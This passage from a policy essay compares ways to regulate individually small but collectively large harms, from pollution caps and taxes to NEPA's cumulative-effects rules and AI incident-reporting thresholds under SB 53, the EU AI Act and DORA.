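A limit on the harm per unit is often the easiest rule to write. Suppose a factory makes 10 million units a year and releases a gram of solvent for each, or 10 tonnes in total. A new rule allows only half a gram per unit, which cuts the total to 5 tonnes. If output then doubles, the total is back at 10 tonnes, although every unit complies. If output instead grows tenfold, the total is 50 tonnes, and returning it to 5 would take a limit of 0.05 grams per unit. British soda output grew too slowly to cancel the benefit of the Alkali Acts, but other industries have grown much faster.

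A rate limit may be enough if harm is proportional to volume and each unit does more good than harm. The limit can still become outdated as a factory grows, because the factory may then produce enough to justify the cost of a better filter. A rate limit fails more seriously when the solvent builds up or when damage begins above a threshold.

| Remedy | What it adds up | What happens if output doubles |
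|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.5 grams per unit | Nothing | Releases double |
| Cap of 5 tonnes | Releases from everyone under the cap | Releases stay at 5 tonnes |
| Tax per gram | Each firm's own releases | The firm's bill doubles unless it becomes cleaner |
| Class action | Losses of everyone in the class | Possible damages rise with the harm |
| Control at a central point | Every unit that passes through that point | The same change covers the extra units |

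A cap suits a harm with a known threshold. If several firms share the cap, the regulator can issue permits for them to trade, so that the firms that can reduce the harm most cheaply make most of the reductions. In 1990, the US Congress set up a system like this for sulfur dioxide from power stations. A separate cap for each producer, like arXiv's limit of two papers a month, is weaker because the total can still rise as the number of producers grows.

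A tax gives a firm a reason to keep reducing its releases after it has met any fixed standard. At one cent per gram, the factory's original 10 tonnes would cost it $100,000 a year, and each tonne it avoided would save $10,000. The regulator needs to know how much damage a gram does, but not which filter is best. It can't be sure how much the factory will release. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when the cost of reductions is uncertain, a tax tends to work better than a cap if each extra tonne does about the same damage, and worse if the damage from each extra tonne rises steeply.

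Most of these rules cost less to enforce at a point that many units pass through. Regulators took the lead out of petrol at the refinery instead of checking what each driver bought. Inspecting 100 refineries at $1,000 each would cost $100,000, while checking 100 million cars at $10 each would cost $1 billion. An AI developer is in a similar position to a refinery, except when people have already downloaded a model and can alter it themselves.

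### Exemptions for small amounts

A de minimis rule exempts amounts below a set size from a law or policy. Suppose a district has ten large firms that each release 90 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and 990 small firms that each release 0.1 tonnes. Each tonne does $2,000 of damage, and inspecting a firm costs $5,000 a year. Each large firm does $180,000 of damage a year, so inspecting it is probably worthwhile. Each small firm does $200 of damage, so an inspection would cost 25 times as much as it could save. The small firms together account for only about 10 percent of the pollution, so exempting them is sensible.

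The district should still keep track of the number of small firms. If it grows to 20,000, they will release 2,000 tonnes a year, more than twice as much as the large firms. Inspecting each one would still be a waste of money, but replacing a solvent they all use might be worthwhile. The district should therefore exempt small firms from inspections but include them in its estimate of the total. Small-scale gold mining shows how far off an estimate could be if it leaves out small producers.

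A large firm could avoid inspection by splitting into 900 companies that each release 0.1 tonnes. The rule could close this loophole by adding together the releases of all companies under one owner. A similar rule for the marsh would count all of a developer's permits together, even if the developer applied for them years apart.

### "Individually minor but collectively significant"

For more than 40 years, US environmental law had a test for this kind of problem. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency can still approve a project after reporting that it would cause serious damage.

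In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the president, issued regulations on how to carry out these studies. Agencies had to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time. If 400 of the county's 1,000 hectares of marsh were already gone, a federal official considering a permit for one more hectare would have had to take into account the 400 and any further reasonably foreseeable losses.

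The first Trump administration repealed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020. Under the replacement rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), agencies generally should not consider effects that were remote in time or place or resulted from a long causal chain. According to *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026), the Biden administration restored cumulative effects in 2022 and kept them in a broader revision in 2024.

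In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had relied on to issue its regulations. CEQ decided that it could no longer bind other agencies and withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective April 2025. It confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026 in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Some commenters had warned that the withdrawal would cause confusion and more lawsuits. CEQ replied that these harms were speculative and that it had no authority to keep the regulations in any case.

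Meanwhile, the Supreme Court narrowed what NEPA itself requires in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board had approved the railway after producing a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the study inadequate, mainly because it did not sufficiently consider the additional oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway could lead to.

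In May 2025 all eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, three of them on narrower grounds. The majority held that an agency has to study the project in front of it but not separate projects, and that courts should defer substantially to agencies on what to include. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* quotes the opinion at length. The American Bar Association's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term* describes an exception for projects so "interrelated and close in time and place" that they amount to a single project within the agency's authority.

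The Court did not specifically say how agencies should treat cumulative effects. Paterson argues that the decision makes studying them optional, because the old definition covered everyone's actions and the Court let agencies stop at the limits of their own authority. In a 2014 study of the Keystone XL oil pipeline, for example, the State Department considered the pipeline's greenhouse gas emissions together with those of another pipeline. Paterson thinks the department could now leave out the other pipeline.

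Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, share the concern but are less certain about the outcome. They warn that the decision could make it harder to stop "segmentation", in which an agency splits one project into several so that each seems to do little harm. The justices also assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls respond that most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time, so there may be no agency that considers the total harm.

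Even a narrow reading of NEPA should require some adding up, because agencies still have to study the effects of their own projects. An agency can't tell how much damage a project's waste will do to a river without knowing what others release into it. Leaving out future projects is easier to justify, because they may never happen.

WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (June 2026), a law firm's review, examined 44 court decisions that applied the ruling. Agencies won more than 80 percent of them. They could still lose if they ignored an obviously adjacent project or skipped cumulative effects altogether, but these cases generally concerned decisions made under the earlier rules. Many agencies' new procedures no longer include a separate duty to study cumulative effects. The Interior Department removed its requirement in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change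 Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. States can still require such studies under their own laws.

### AI rules that judge incidents one at a time

Rules for reporting AI incidents are much newer and mostly lack a test of this kind. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was and whether earlier incidents had the same root cause. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied the details to see when the result would change.

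They also compared existing rules as of April 2026. California's SB 53 covers the most advanced AI models, and the EU AI Act covers AI more broadly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms.

| Rule | Examples of what counts as serious | Related incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for grouping |
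| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Recognises that harm can spread "at scale" but sets out no way to detect patterns |
| DORA | More than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, or a loss of over €100,000 | Firms must group incidents with the same root cause |

Suppose a faulty update causes 12 outages at a bank, and each affects 10,000 different clients. No single outage reaches the 100,000-client threshold, but DORA requires the bank to count them together, which brings the total to 120,000.

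In one of the ten AI incidents, thousands of people acting independently used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of minors. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would score 4 or 5. The harm from one image is small only compared with thresholds such as 50 deaths, and it may be devastating for the person shown.

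The paper is not entirely consistent about the total. When the researchers scored the incident against more exact descriptions of harm, it scored 3 in several categories and no higher in any, and the scale had no way to combine those scores. Grouping incidents is therefore not enough if the severity scale doesn't account for there being millions of them.

Other harms are continuous. At any time, some ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, and there is no particular event to report. A rule that applied whenever many people in several countries were affected would apply permanently, and officials would soon ignore it. Financial firms measure the normal level of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance, and Gomez and colleagues suggest handling these harms the same way. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously.

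This could work, but the alarm should depend on the number of people as well as the rate. If ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 800 million to 1.6 billion and the share with these signs stayed at 0.07 percent, the number of people with them would rise from 560,000 to 1.12 million. ChatGPT would be replying to twice as many vulnerable people, whether or not it had made any of them ill.

AI developers are often the only ones who can see early signs of harm, but they have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Finding a pattern across several companies' products would also require the companies to share data.

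The researchers used only ten incidents, which they chose and scored themselves, so their sample can't show how often cumulative harm goes unreported. But their finding that SB 53 and the AI Act have no working method for grouping incidents doesn't depend on the sample, because it comes from the wording of the laws.

### The case against adding up more

The Supreme Court mainly objected to NEPA's cost. The Utah railway study ran to about 41 pages per mile of track. The board approved the railway in December 2021, but construction had not begun by May 2025. The majority thought fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer studies. Kranz and Perls reply that NEPA rarely delays a project significantly, and that when it does, the reason is often a shortage of agency staff combined with inconsistent and overlapping standards.

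Adding up small harms doesn't have to take much work, though. The county could keep a running total of its lost marsh on a single page. An AI company can estimate its total number of bad answers from a random sample, without a report on each one. With a sample of 10,000 conversations, it could measure a failure rate of 1 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points, whether it handled a million conversations a day or a billion. Rare failures would need much larger samples.

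Causation is a more serious problem. Gomez and colleagues found that in cases of psychological harm, nobody could say whether a single interaction with a chatbot had caused it. Adding up a million such cases doesn't remove this doubt, so a comparison group from a staged release would be better evidence.

How broadly a rule defines a shared cause also matters. Gomez and colleagues allow for technical causes, causes in a model's capabilities, and "contextual" causes. A regulator could stretch the last of these to connect almost any two incidents. It would be safer to start with causes such as a faulty update or an image generator that accepts abusive requests. Grouping incidents by causes like these should also add little work, since the developer has to find the cause anyway to fix it.

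Finally, a total that includes only harms can make any popular product look dangerous. Before restricting an AI system that gives 10,000 dangerous medical answers a week, a regulator should also consider its benefits. But nobody has to weigh the benefits against the harms before reporting the errors, and if the developer can prevent most of the errors cheaply, it should do so however useful the product is. McKenna and Hartzog similarly say that paying more attention to scale does not always mean more regulation, and often affects how to regulate more than whether to.
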